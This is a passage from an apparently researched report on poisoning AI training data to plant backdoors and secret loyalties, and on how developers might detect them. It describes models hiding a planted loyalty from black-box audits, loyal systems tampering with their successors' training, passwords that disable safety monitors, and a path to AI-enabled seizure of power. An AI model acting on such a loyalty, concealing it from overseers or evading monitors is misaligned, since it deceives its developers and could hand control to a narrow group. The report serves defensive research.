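One remedy, mixing the bad examples with good ones, can leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for those trained on 90%. The models had learned to treat the format as a trigger, though nobody had designed it as one.

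Another remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked much better. After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, and only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned in the code-like format. That is still about ten times the rate on standard questions, but the later training had removed most of the bad behaviour as well as hiding what remained.

Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Their GPT-4.1 models again looked fine on standard questions, but when a question came with a similar educational explanation, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. The educational framing therefore did not fully prevent misalignment, at least in some models.

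Similar behaviour has appeared in training that is closer to commercial practice. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others, in which models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

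This matters for outsiders because their material would almost always reach the model mixed with far more ordinary data. The model could then misbehave only when its input shares some feature with the planted text, even if the attacker had planned no trigger. That would make the attack harder to notice but also less useful, since the attacker might not know what sets it off.

### A model loyal to one politician

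Insecure code harms users without benefiting anyone in particular. Lamerton and Roger's experiment, published in May 2026, comes closer to covert influence because the planted behaviour serves a principal.

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. They wanted the models to encourage a user, even towards violence, if the user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit a particular politician. In any other conversation, the models were meant to behave like standard assistants.

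They then tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI model. Of these, 200 had both the right situation and the right politician, 200 had the right politician but the wrong situation, and 100 had the right situation but a different politician. The table shows how often the loyalty activated when it should, and how often the model behaved normally when it should. Lamerton and Roger call the second property selectivity.

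| Model size (parameters) | Activated in the right situation | Normal in the wrong situation | Normal with another politician | KL divergence on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |

An AI judge classified these conversations. It agreed with human labels in 45 of the 50 cases the researchers checked, and all five errors were false alarms. So the true activation rates are probably a little lower than the table shows, and the models may be slightly more selective.

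The last column shows how much the training changed the models' replies in ordinary conversations. At each point in a reply, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities before and after the training:

*KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))*

Here *P(v)* is the original model's probability for token *v*, *Q(v)* is the trained model's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Lamerton and Roger averaged this result over replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

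Suppose the original model gives each of two possible next words a 50% chance. If training shifts those chances to about 54.5% and 45.5%, the divergence is 0.004, a change too small for any user to notice.

The low averages are evidence against a broad side effect, even though the planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is surely at least as bad as insecure code. They are much weaker evidence about rare situations. A model could behave completely differently in one conversation in a million, which might be the only one an attacker cares about, without measurably changing the average.

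Lamerton and Roger also trained three models with 7 billion parameters on data in which planted conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. They lowered the share by adding ordinary data, keeping the number of planted examples roughly constant at about 48,000 exposures. The loyalty activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the situations meant to trigger it, with no clear trend as the share fell. This fits the earlier evidence that for behaviour with a trigger, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data.

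### What the auditors could find

An auditor's chances depend on what they already know, so Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | A model can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | A model can have a secret loyalty that activates in certain situations |
| 3 | The same as level 2, plus the situation that activates this model's loyalty |
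| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the principal |
| 5 | Both the situation and the principal |

All the audits were black-box. Five methods, which Lamerton and Roger call static audits, used fixed prompts. One asked the model directly about its loyalties. Two supplied the beginning of an answer, either as a normal reply or as private notes, and let the model continue. Another removed the usual chat format, and the last let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each method produced 30 replies per model at each level.

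At levels 1, 2 and 3, none of the five methods exposed the loyalty in any model. At level 4, where the auditors knew the principal, they exposed it in 0% to 17% of replies, depending on the method and the model. Asking directly worked best, succeeding in 17% of replies from the middle model and 10% from each of the other two. Supplying the beginning of an answer never worked at this level. The largest model was not clearly easier or harder to expose than the smallest.

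The failure at level 3 is perhaps the most surprising, because those auditors knew exactly when the loyalty activated. But the model acted for only one politician, and the auditors still had to guess which one.

The zeros don't prove that the loyalty was impossible to find. Each model gave 150 replies per level across the five methods, and zero out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. A well-funded auditor could collect many thousands of replies, but that would also bring more false confessions, because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. Across all the static audits, an AI judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers rejected 35 of those after checking them manually. They could do this because they knew what they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

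Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits another model by holding whole conversations with it. At the first three levels, the loyalty did not activate in those conversations, and Petri's scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the loyalty activated in 40% to 50% of conversations. This result was hard to interpret because the original model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had no loyalty, gave similar-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, probably because it was worse at refusing extreme requests.

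Comparing several politicians helps with this problem. When the auditors asked the 7-billion-parameter model about the politician it was loyal to at level 5, 18% of replies revealed the loyalty. When they asked about four other politicians, 4% to 8% of replies appeared to reveal one. An auditor with a short list of suspects could therefore check each of them, but an open-ended search would take many more conversations. Covering 100 possible situations and 200 possible principals, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 400,000.

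These results don't cover auditors with more access. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found planted conversations. Other researchers look for backdoors inside the model, for example in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

### Misfires early in training

Lamerton and Roger did find one visible sign of tampering, in a simpler model they trained for comparison. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made it declare its love for the politician. The backdoor was much easier to plant than the loyalty. It worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach roughly 70%.

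At first, however, the model also declared its love when the trigger was absent. These misfires peaked at 21% of inputs after about 1,000 examples, then fell to 1% by 16,000. The model seems to have learned the response before it learned to limit it to the trigger. That fits the idea that a general change is easier to learn than a conditional one, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

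If other backdoors develop in the same way, testing only the finished model would miss the stages when the evidence is strongest. Developers could also run ordinary prompts through checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. At a misfire rate of 21%, ten prompts would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one misfire. At 1%, a similar chance would require about 230 prompts.

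This would be a cheap test, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The evidence comes from a single training run.
- A declaration of love for a politician is hard to miss. A small security flaw in a long program is not, and a tester might read it as an ordinary mistake.
- The misfires were common only for a short part of the training, so a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely could miss them.
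- Lamerton and Roger report no such curve for the loyalty itself, so it may not have misfired in the same way.

Poisoned pretraining data might never cause such misfires, because it would be mixed with far more ordinary text. A company that downloads a doctored open-weight model normally gets only the final weights, so it has no earlier checkpoints to test.

Developers could also compare the weights of successive checkpoints. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a method for detecting harmful fine-tuning this way. The method's original reference examples did not cover backdoors, so the researchers had to add examples of known backdoors. A developer facing an unfamiliar backdoor may not have suitable examples.

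### How visible is each kind of influence?

Lamerton and Roger's audits are the most direct evidence on secret loyalties, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers wrote the planted conversations and controlled the entire fine-tuning run, which few outsiders could do. The loyalty was also narrow, because they had decided in advance what the model would do and for whom.

The loyalty was also unreliable. It activated about 70% of the time in the prepared conversations, but only 40% to 50% of the time in conversations that Petri improvised with full information about the loyalty. In the three models trained on diluted data, it activated in just 3 of 60 such conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty often didn't activate, rather than because it was well hidden. An attacker with better data could make it more reliable, but that might also make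 it easier to provoke.

The answer to the heading differs by kind of influence:

| Kind of influence | Would ordinary use or standard tests reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Openly bad behaviour without a trigger | Often, because it tends to spread to other subjects |
| General damage from corrupted data | Yes, if it is large enough to lower measured quality |
| Constant bias | Only if somebody asks about the subject often enough |
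| A preference passed on through ordinary-looking data | Probably, if somebody asks about that preference |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger | Rarely in a finished model, but perhaps early in training |
| Bad behaviour behind an accidental trigger | Only if a test happens to resemble the planted data |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Probably not, on the evidence of small models |
| Broad secret loyalty | Unknown |

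A constant bias is easy to find only when it is strong. Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference in their largest model. After pretraining, a tester would need roughly 100 comparisons per model to have a good chance of detecting it. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the preference, which raised that number to more than 4,000. A bias that small does little in any one conversation, but it could add up over the millions of conversations a popular model has.

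A broad secret loyalty could be easier or harder to notice than a narrow one. A model that looked for many different ways to help its principal would act more often, and in more varied situations, than Lamerton and Roger's models did, which would give people more chances to notice a pattern. But a capable model might hold back whenever a conversation looked like a test. A less capable one might fail to recognize tests and be caught early, so the first attempts at such a loyalty could be easier to detect than later ones.

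## How could covert influence lead to catastrophe?

In the worst case, a model with a hidden loyalty would help build its successors and pass its loyalty on to them, until one person or state controlled the AI systems that a government and its army depend on. No experiment has come close to demonstrating this whole sequence. Lesser harms, such as sabotaged code, require far fewer steps, and some require little more than the backdoors that researchers have already planted in small models.

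### When a planted behaviour acts, and what it can do

The danger of a hidden behaviour depends on how readily it activates and how much the model can then do. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues call these *activation breadth* and *action breadth*. At the narrow end of activation, only a single password triggers the behaviour; at the broad end, the model assesses every conversation for chances to help its principal. Its actions can range from one response that the attacker fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful.

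| Example | When it activates | What the model does | Have experiments reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backdoor | A chosen string or file path appears | One action, fixed in advance | Yes, including through poisoned pretraining data |
| Narrow loyalty | A certain kind of situation involving the principal | One kind of action, in the model's own words | Yes, when researchers controlled the fine-tuning |
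| Constant search for ways to serve the principal | Whenever the model sees a good opportunity | Anything it judges helpful and safe to try | No public example |

A behaviour can be narrow in when it is active but broad in what it does, or the reverse. A password might switch on a loyalty that then serves its principal by any available means. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, such a model pursues its goal in the same way as one that never needed a password. Or a model might be active all the time but help its principal in only one way, such as by dropping its usual refusals when a task would benefit them.

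Published experiments have tested loyalties that are narrow, or nearly so, on both dimensions. The politician loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is slightly broader than a fixed backdoor, because the models responded to a type of situation and composed their own encouragement. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee is most worried about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension, which have the least evidence behind them.

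### Harms that need only a few steps

Sabotaged code is probably the most practical attack. An intelligence service normally has to find a separate way into each company it targets. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, one compromised coding agent gives the attacker access by sabotaging the code of every customer whose software looks American. The developer discovers the problem after nine months. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the sabotaged code, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years of software.

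The scenario assumes more than any experiment has shown. The agent has to write subtle flaws suited to each program, whereas Hu and colleagues' agent ran one fixed command. The scenario also assumes that the attackers first steal employees' credentials. Even so, it involves few steps. It doesn't require automated research or successor models, and the agent never has to understand what its principal wants.

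Slanted advice could do harm without any single answer looking wrong. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a system that leads intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary, or that slants the briefings policymakers receive. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, so a slight slant in one popular model could affect many decisions.

There is some evidence that people would go along with a covertly biased AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic trial in which participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour particular options, and participants chose those options 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agents changed people's minds, since participants might have picked many of those options anyway. A slant learned in training might also be weaker or clumsier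 than one that comes from explicit instructions, as it did in the trial.

Even a simple backdoor could do more harm in a military system. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could train an autonomous weapon to avoid targets with a particular visual marking. This backdoor is narrow on both dimensions, and Carlini and colleagues did something similar when they made an image-recognition model mislabel a chosen picture. A weapons developer would presumably choose its images more carefully than the people who compile web datasets, so an outsider might have to go through a supplier. An outsider is more likely to gain access through general-purpose models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that millions of military personnel already use these models on classified networks and that the models support targeting.

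### Three routes through automated AI research

Harms like these could be disastrous, but people could still find the compromised model and replace it. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson argues that they might lose that ability once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, which would make data poisoning potentially catastrophic. Until then, people build each new model, so an attacker has to plant a loyalty in each one. After that point, a model loyal to the attacker could plant the same loyalty in the next model. Davidson calls the note rough and is less confident in it than in his finished work. It describes three attacks.

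The most ambitious is a loyalty that is always active. It would lead to catastrophe in five steps:

1. An attacker plants a goal such as advancing one person's interests and spreading the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems.
2. The developer lets the model carry out nearly all of its AI research.
3. The model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share the loyalty.
4. Every superintelligent system the company builds ends up with it. (Superintelligent means far more capable than any human.)
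5. Those systems seize power for the principal.

An outsider is most likely to fail at the first step. Nobody has publicly built a model with such a broad loyalty, even with full control of its training, and an outsider usually has only a small part of that control. The third step is also fragile because it has to work repeatedly. If a loyalty had a 90% chance of surviving each new generation of models, it would have only a 59% chance of surviving five. But more capable models might get better at passing the loyalty on.

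Davidson also thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger have since shown that a narrow loyalty can escape such audits, but Davidson may still be right about a loyalty that is always active.

A password makes the loyalty easier to hide. In Davidson's version, an insider places the password in the company's code or in a system prompt once AI systems do nearly all the company's research. Copies of the model that read the password pass it to other copies they work with. Once most copies are "infected", they tamper with the next models so that those are loyal without a password, and the chain continues as before.

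The least plausible step in this scenario is probably the password's spread from copy to copy. Each new session starts without the password and has to receive it again, and every transfer could leave the same text in the company's logs. Rare strings can also be unreliable triggers, as they were in Hu and colleagues' experiments. An outsider would need a person or file to carry the password into the company.

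In the last of the three attacks, the password removes the model's safeguards. The model becomes "helpful-only", meaning it follows whatever instructions come next, including harmful ones. It has no loyalty to anyone, but an insider could use it to help plant a secret loyalty in a future model. The same password might also disable models that the company uses as monitors, which would make the attack more dangerous than ordinary access to an unrestricted model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment that planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with very little poisoned data.

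Davidson finds this attack much less worrying than the other two but possibly much harder to prevent. The first step is closest to existing evidence, since Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor through fine-tuning. The later step is the weakest because, although the password gives the attacker a capable assistant, someone still has to insert a loyalty into a model under development without alerting colleagues or leaving evidence in the logs.

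The first step may already have happened. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, trained on it and then let users bypass its safeguards. If so, an outsider has changed a deployed model through its training data, which nobody has shown for any of the propaganda campaigns. But Banerjee and Aarne rely on a write-up that the researcher co-authored, and a bypass can work on a model that never trained on it, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

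### From one company's models to political power

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes how a company's loyal AI systems could lead to control of a country. The systems pass their loyalty to later generations until institutions such as the military deploy loyal systems. The military would presumably test them carefully first, but Forethought doubts that this would be enough, particularly if the company's technology were well ahead of its overseers'.

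A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a plotter would need far fewer people. Forethought also warns that a small group could gain exclusive access to AI with skills useful for a coup, including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A secret loyalty could help a group get that access or hide it, though a group could also get it without one.

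*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a secretly loyal model has a human ally from the start. An AI system with a goal that no human shares has to acquire money, authority and legal protection for itself, whereas a model that serves a chief executive or a government can use what its principal already has and advise on actions that only the principal could take.

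A model that is truly loyal to its principal has little reason to wipe out humanity, because the principal needs to stay alive and probably cares about family, associates and a legacy. The danger is closer to permanent rule by one person or group.

The political part of the chain also has weak points. Armies buy from several suppliers and keep people in command, and they could limit what AI systems control. A loyalty in one company's models would probably be absent from its rivals' models, so a government could use one company's models to check another's. Banerjee accepts that this protection would fail if a single company pulled far ahead, which he thinks is more likely than not. Forethought's scenario also depends on such a lead.

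### How much AI research do AI systems do now?

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies and carry out a growing share of the research. People still choose the research's general direction and approve the major decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues, who mostly work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the companies' figures up to November 2026. Anthropic rates research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the fifth level, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research work was at that level, up from less than 1% in February. On the fourth level, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. No category that Anthropic measured was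 fully autonomous. At OpenAI, AI agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday of a human researcher.

These figures mostly measure activity. An agent that spends five days on a bad idea adds to OpenAI's figure without advancing its research. The companies also produce the numbers themselves.

Independent evidence is more limited. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI capabilities, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

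METR published its own assessment of Anthropic in November. As Pistillo and colleagues summarise it, the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and internal AI systems had probably contributed. But redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how much those systems contributed.

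Public evidence suggests that AI has not reached Davidson's threshold of matching human experts at AI research as a whole, since people still supervise all of that research and choose the questions. That may change soon, as Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to remove people from the process entirely between 2027 and 2028. The companies may be too optimistic, but they also decide how much authority to give the systems, and competition could push them to hand it over before that is warranted.

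The danger may also start below Davidson's threshold. Banerjee estimates in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that an AI system with junior-level skills in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research could pass on a loyalty, as long as it could run a project from start to finish and get around the company's oversight. Agents that lead a quarter of Anthropic's research might already have much of the technical skill, though there is no evidence that they have any loyalty to pass on.

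People already review little of this work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one transcript in a million. That could be enough if the monitors sent people the few cases that matter, but Anthropic has not extensively tested the final steps, in which AI summarises the flagged cases and people review them. If a loyal model altered its successor's training data, the only reader might be another AI system, possibly with the same loyalty.

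Developers may train the models that automate research in 2027 or 2028 partly on web pages that exist today. An outsider who wanted to influence those models could therefore start before the models can do that research.

### Three conditions that must hold together

A catastrophic loyalty would need more than automated research. In a May 2026 post, Banerjee argues that three conditions must hold at the same time, and expects that they will within a few years.

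The *loyalty* condition is that the model understands the principal's goal and has learned to pursue it in the way the attacker intended. Banerjee thinks models already meet this condition or soon will, partly because planted loyalties did not spread in the two experiments. This seems too confident, since both experiments tested simple goals, and a model that picks its own actions has many more ways to misunderstand what the principal wants.

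The *concealment* condition is that the model can hide its loyalty from the developer and other legitimate overseers. Banerjee is least sure about this condition. A developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and prevent it from communicating privately, which nobody can do to a human spy. However, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones researchers had deliberately misaligned.

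The *capability and affordance* condition is that the model is capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to make a difference. Banerjee names three abilities that could each be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research first, regards superhuman persuasion as speculative, and thinks physical control could take a long time.

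The three conditions may conflict. A model that isn't very capable might meet the loyalty condition for a simple goal, but it couldn't hide its loyalty well or do much damage. More capable models would be better at both, but their developers should also have more capable AI systems to search for hidden loyalties. Whether all three conditions ever hold at once therefore depends on how quickly defences improve, as well as on how capable the models are.

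### Reasons to doubt the threat

Developers don't yet know how to make a model reliably pursue the goals they intend, and an attacker faces the same problem with less access. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats this as a real obstacle. An attacker who thinks they have planted a loyalty could hand power to systems that turn out to pursue other goals, and a cautious attacker might never take that risk.

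But according to the same post, this obstacle probably doesn't give much protection, since some attackers might accept a 90% chance of losing control to AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. A failed attempt could also be terrible for everyone else, because a model that doesn't acquire the attacker's intended goal could still acquire another dangerous hidden goal. The difficulty of alignment is therefore better evidence that attackers would fail than that the public would be safe.

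A loyal model also needs a way to find out what its principal wants now, since people's interests change, and to distinguish the principal's instructions from anyone else's. It might recognise the principal by a password, private knowledge or writing style. Defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does, which is more practical because there are few plausible principals.

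This objection is strongest against a loyalty to a private individual who gives orders. A model loyal to a government could learn a lot about that government's aims from official statements and the news, without any contact. A narrow loyalty needs no instructions, because the attacker has already decided what the model should do. Even a model loyal to an individual could act on a goal that rarely changes, such as keeping that person in power.

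Deterrence is another reason for hope, because an attacker usually has a career, money or freedom to lose. But the threat of punishment has to outweigh the reward, which could be control of a country. If an attacker valued success 100 times as much as avoiding punishment, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 99% to deter them. Deterrence would be weaker still if loyalties can arise by accident, because an attacker could then blame a planted loyalty on a quirk of training. That excuse would be less believable if someone had obviously tried to conceal the loyalty.

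The most important objection for outsiders is that they may lack the access the worst cases require. Both of Davidson's password attacks involve an insider. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at leading developers by the time AI research is automated. He also thinks the attacker would probably wait for an automated AI researcher and direct it to plant the loyalty. That would require access to the company's internal systems, which an anonymous web author doesn't have.

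Web text also enters early, during pretraining, so its influence has to survive nearly all the training that follows. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run. Even that loyalty has to survive the last three months, so he thinks the attacker would also need to make the model resist later changes to its goals. Hu and colleagues showed that a fixed command planted in pretraining data can survive later training in a small model, but nobody has shown this for a goal.

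An outsider who breaks into an AI developer may replace a model instead of poisoning its data. Davidson thinks the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI is probably to swap a widely deployed model for a doctored version that no one has audited, and he suspects that leading companies can't yet reliably prevent this. So the outsider most able to cause a catastrophe is probably a state that can hack a developer or recruit its staff. Someone who can only publish text is more likely to cause the lesser harms than a catastrophe, especially through a backdoor in a coding agent.

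## Can poisoned data be caught before training?

Developers can catch some poisoned data before training, mainly when it is openly harmful and makes up at least a few per cent of a small dataset. Nobody has shown that developers can reliably find a few hundred harmless-looking poisoned documents in pretraining data.

Developers have three main defences. They can inspect the data's content, check its *provenance* (where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since), or trace a model's bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it, which researchers call *attribution*. Attribution usually comes too late for the model that misbehaved, but it can help clean the data for the next one.

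### Reading the data

The simplest filters look for banned words, strange strings or statistically unusual text. They take little compute and work on crude poison, because a rare string that recurs in hundreds of documents stands out. They are much weaker when the trigger is a normal part of the text. *SCOUT* (2025) tested attacks whose triggers were ordinary healthcare terms, and found that defences based on odd wording or unsafe content fail if the text stays fluent and on topic. Its own defence measures how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular class of answer. This suits a model that sorts text into a few classes, but it is less clear how to apply it to a chatbot, which has far more possible answers.

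A language model can also read the data and judge what it means. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data they used to plant loyalty to a politician. They drew 100 conversations at random from each of their three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The table, based on *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, shows what received the top rating.

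| Poisoned share of the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Of these, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that even at the lowest share, a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a dataset of this kind, since someone could read all three flagged conversations in a few minutes. Their black-box audits did much worse when the auditor didn't know the politician's name.

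However, the samples are too small to show how quickly the monitor gets worse as the poison becomes rarer. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 92%, and one out of three with 6% to 79%. The monitor also seems to have missed more than half of the poisoned conversations. At a poisoned share of 12.5%, a sample of 100 should contain 12 or 13 of them, and only five got the top rating. The task was also fairly easy, because the planted conversations encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that better-crafted data might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

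The last column of the table is the most useful for thinking about larger datasets. Each sample produced two false alarms, while the number of correct flags fell as the amount of poison fell. If the poison were much rarer, nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

### Why a few per cent is so much easier

The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers:

*correct share = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)*

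Here *p* is the poisoned share of the data, *c* is the share of poisoned documents the filter catches, and *f* is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags.

Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents, or about 100,000. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flag in 400 would be correct. Lamerton and Roger's monitor gave its top rating to roughly 2% of clean conversations. At that rate, the filter would raise about two million false alarms, and at most about one flag in 8,000 would be correct.

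Sampling doesn't help either. In this example, a random sample of 100 documents would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any poison. To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, the developer would need to sample about 1.2 million, so in practice the filter has to read everything. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes a model about a third of the computation needed to train it on that token, so a filter model as large as the one being trained would be very expensive. One a hundredth the size would be affordable but worse at spotting poison.

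Pretraining data is also much messier than Lamerton and Roger's data. A conversation that encourages violence stands out among ordinary chatbot requests, but less so on the web, where there are many crime novels, extremist forums and news reports about crime and extremism. The same monitor would probably raise more false alarms on pretraining data.

A developer could avoid the false-alarm problem by deleting everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of the data would hardly matter, unless the losses were concentrated in a subject the model needs, such as computer security. If the filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through would have to plant 2,500. That could defeat a casual attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, though perhaps not a state. But the developer would also be deleting the evidence of an attack, and might never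 learn that someone had tried.

All this assumes that the filter can recognise the poison, which may not be true. The number lists in subliminal learning contain nothing that a reader could object to. *Winter Soldier* (2025) taught a language model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training data, by altering less than 0.005% of that data. The technique was meant to let dataset owners check whether someone has trained on their data, but it also means that a developer can't rely on searching the data for the planted behaviour itself. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 data-level defences did not reliably remove a planted influence, although some of the same filters caught cruder poison.

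Combining inspection with tests of the model might work better. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent gets the customer's dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, and uses what it finds in the data to decide how to test the result. It caught about half of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 21 would be correct. A company could handle that many false alarms, because it would be investigating a few customers rather than 100,000 web pages. But the agent would still miss about half of the attacks, and part of the check has to wait until after training.

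### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Attribution starts from something the model did. It estimates how that output would have changed if the developer had removed a training example or given it a different weight, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without the example, but nobody can do that for every document. Some methods instead retrain on random subsets of the data. Others use *influence functions*, which approximate the effect from the finished model:

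*influence = g_badᵀ H⁻¹ g_doc*

A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. *g_doc* is the gradient for the training document, and *g_bad* is the gradient for the bad output. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training error curves as the weights change. The score is positive if learning from the document pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the bad output more likely. *H* is far too large to compute in full for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

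Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested several such methods on a backdoor. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which taught the model to change the sentiment of its answer when a trigger appeared. They then used each method to rank the training examples by their estimated influence on outputs in which the backdoor had activated. Among the 100 examples that the six older methods ranked highest, about 3% to 10% were poisoned. Picking at random would give 5%, so those methods were close to useless.

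Li and colleagues' own method found poison almost 100% of the time. It compares the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and how that activity would have to change to produce the start of the answer, rather than gradients across all the weights. In a related test on openly harmful examples, it took 0.37 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 20 hours for standard influence functions. It still worked on a model with 70 billion parameters.

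The result is impressive, but it is limited evidence that attribution can find hidden backdoors. The researchers already had outputs in which the backdoor had activated, which a developer who suspects nothing would not have. Every planted example also contained the same trigger, so an investigator who knew the trigger could have found the examples with an ordinary text search. The test on false facts is perhaps more informative, because it involved no trigger. The researchers mixed 100 examples containing a factual error into 900 clean ones. Of the 100 examples the new method ranked highest, 88% to 98% contained the error, compared with 11% to 53% for the older methods. Attribution could therefore help a developer trace the source of a falsehood that users notice a model repeating.

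Attribution is much harder for pretraining data. *STRIDE* (2026) reports attribution for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be about 550 times larger. Researchers usually test a method by retraining the model on random subsets of the data and checking whether the attribution scores predict how its outputs change. This is quite different from searching for poisoned documents, because a method could do well on average and still miss 250 unusual documents. Even this test isn't easy, since a simple baseline that compares the words in documents had a correlation below 0.1 at every model size.

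The meaning of the scores is also uncertain. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated influence functions on small models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers deliberately chose behaviours that seemed to depend on specific training examples, yet interactions between examples still played a considerable role. Such interactions could make it hard to trace a backdoor that 250 documents plant together, since removing any one of them might change almost nothing. The scores can also vary with the randomness of training, and the study used only one training run per setting. Existing benchmarks disagree about which methods work best, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* argues that the cause can't be identified because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

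One kind of score can flag poisoned examples before training. Shah and colleagues compared how likely a model was to write each training example with and without an instruction to have a particular trait, such as a love of owls. A large difference, meaning a high score, suggests that the example carries the trait. Training on the highest-scoring number lists passed on the preference strongly, while training on the lowest-scoring ones passed on almost nothing for most animals. A developer could therefore remove high-scoring examples even if no person could see anything wrong with them. But the developer has to guess the trait first, and could practically check for loyalty to a dozen governments but not to every company, politician and cause.

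### Checking where the data came from

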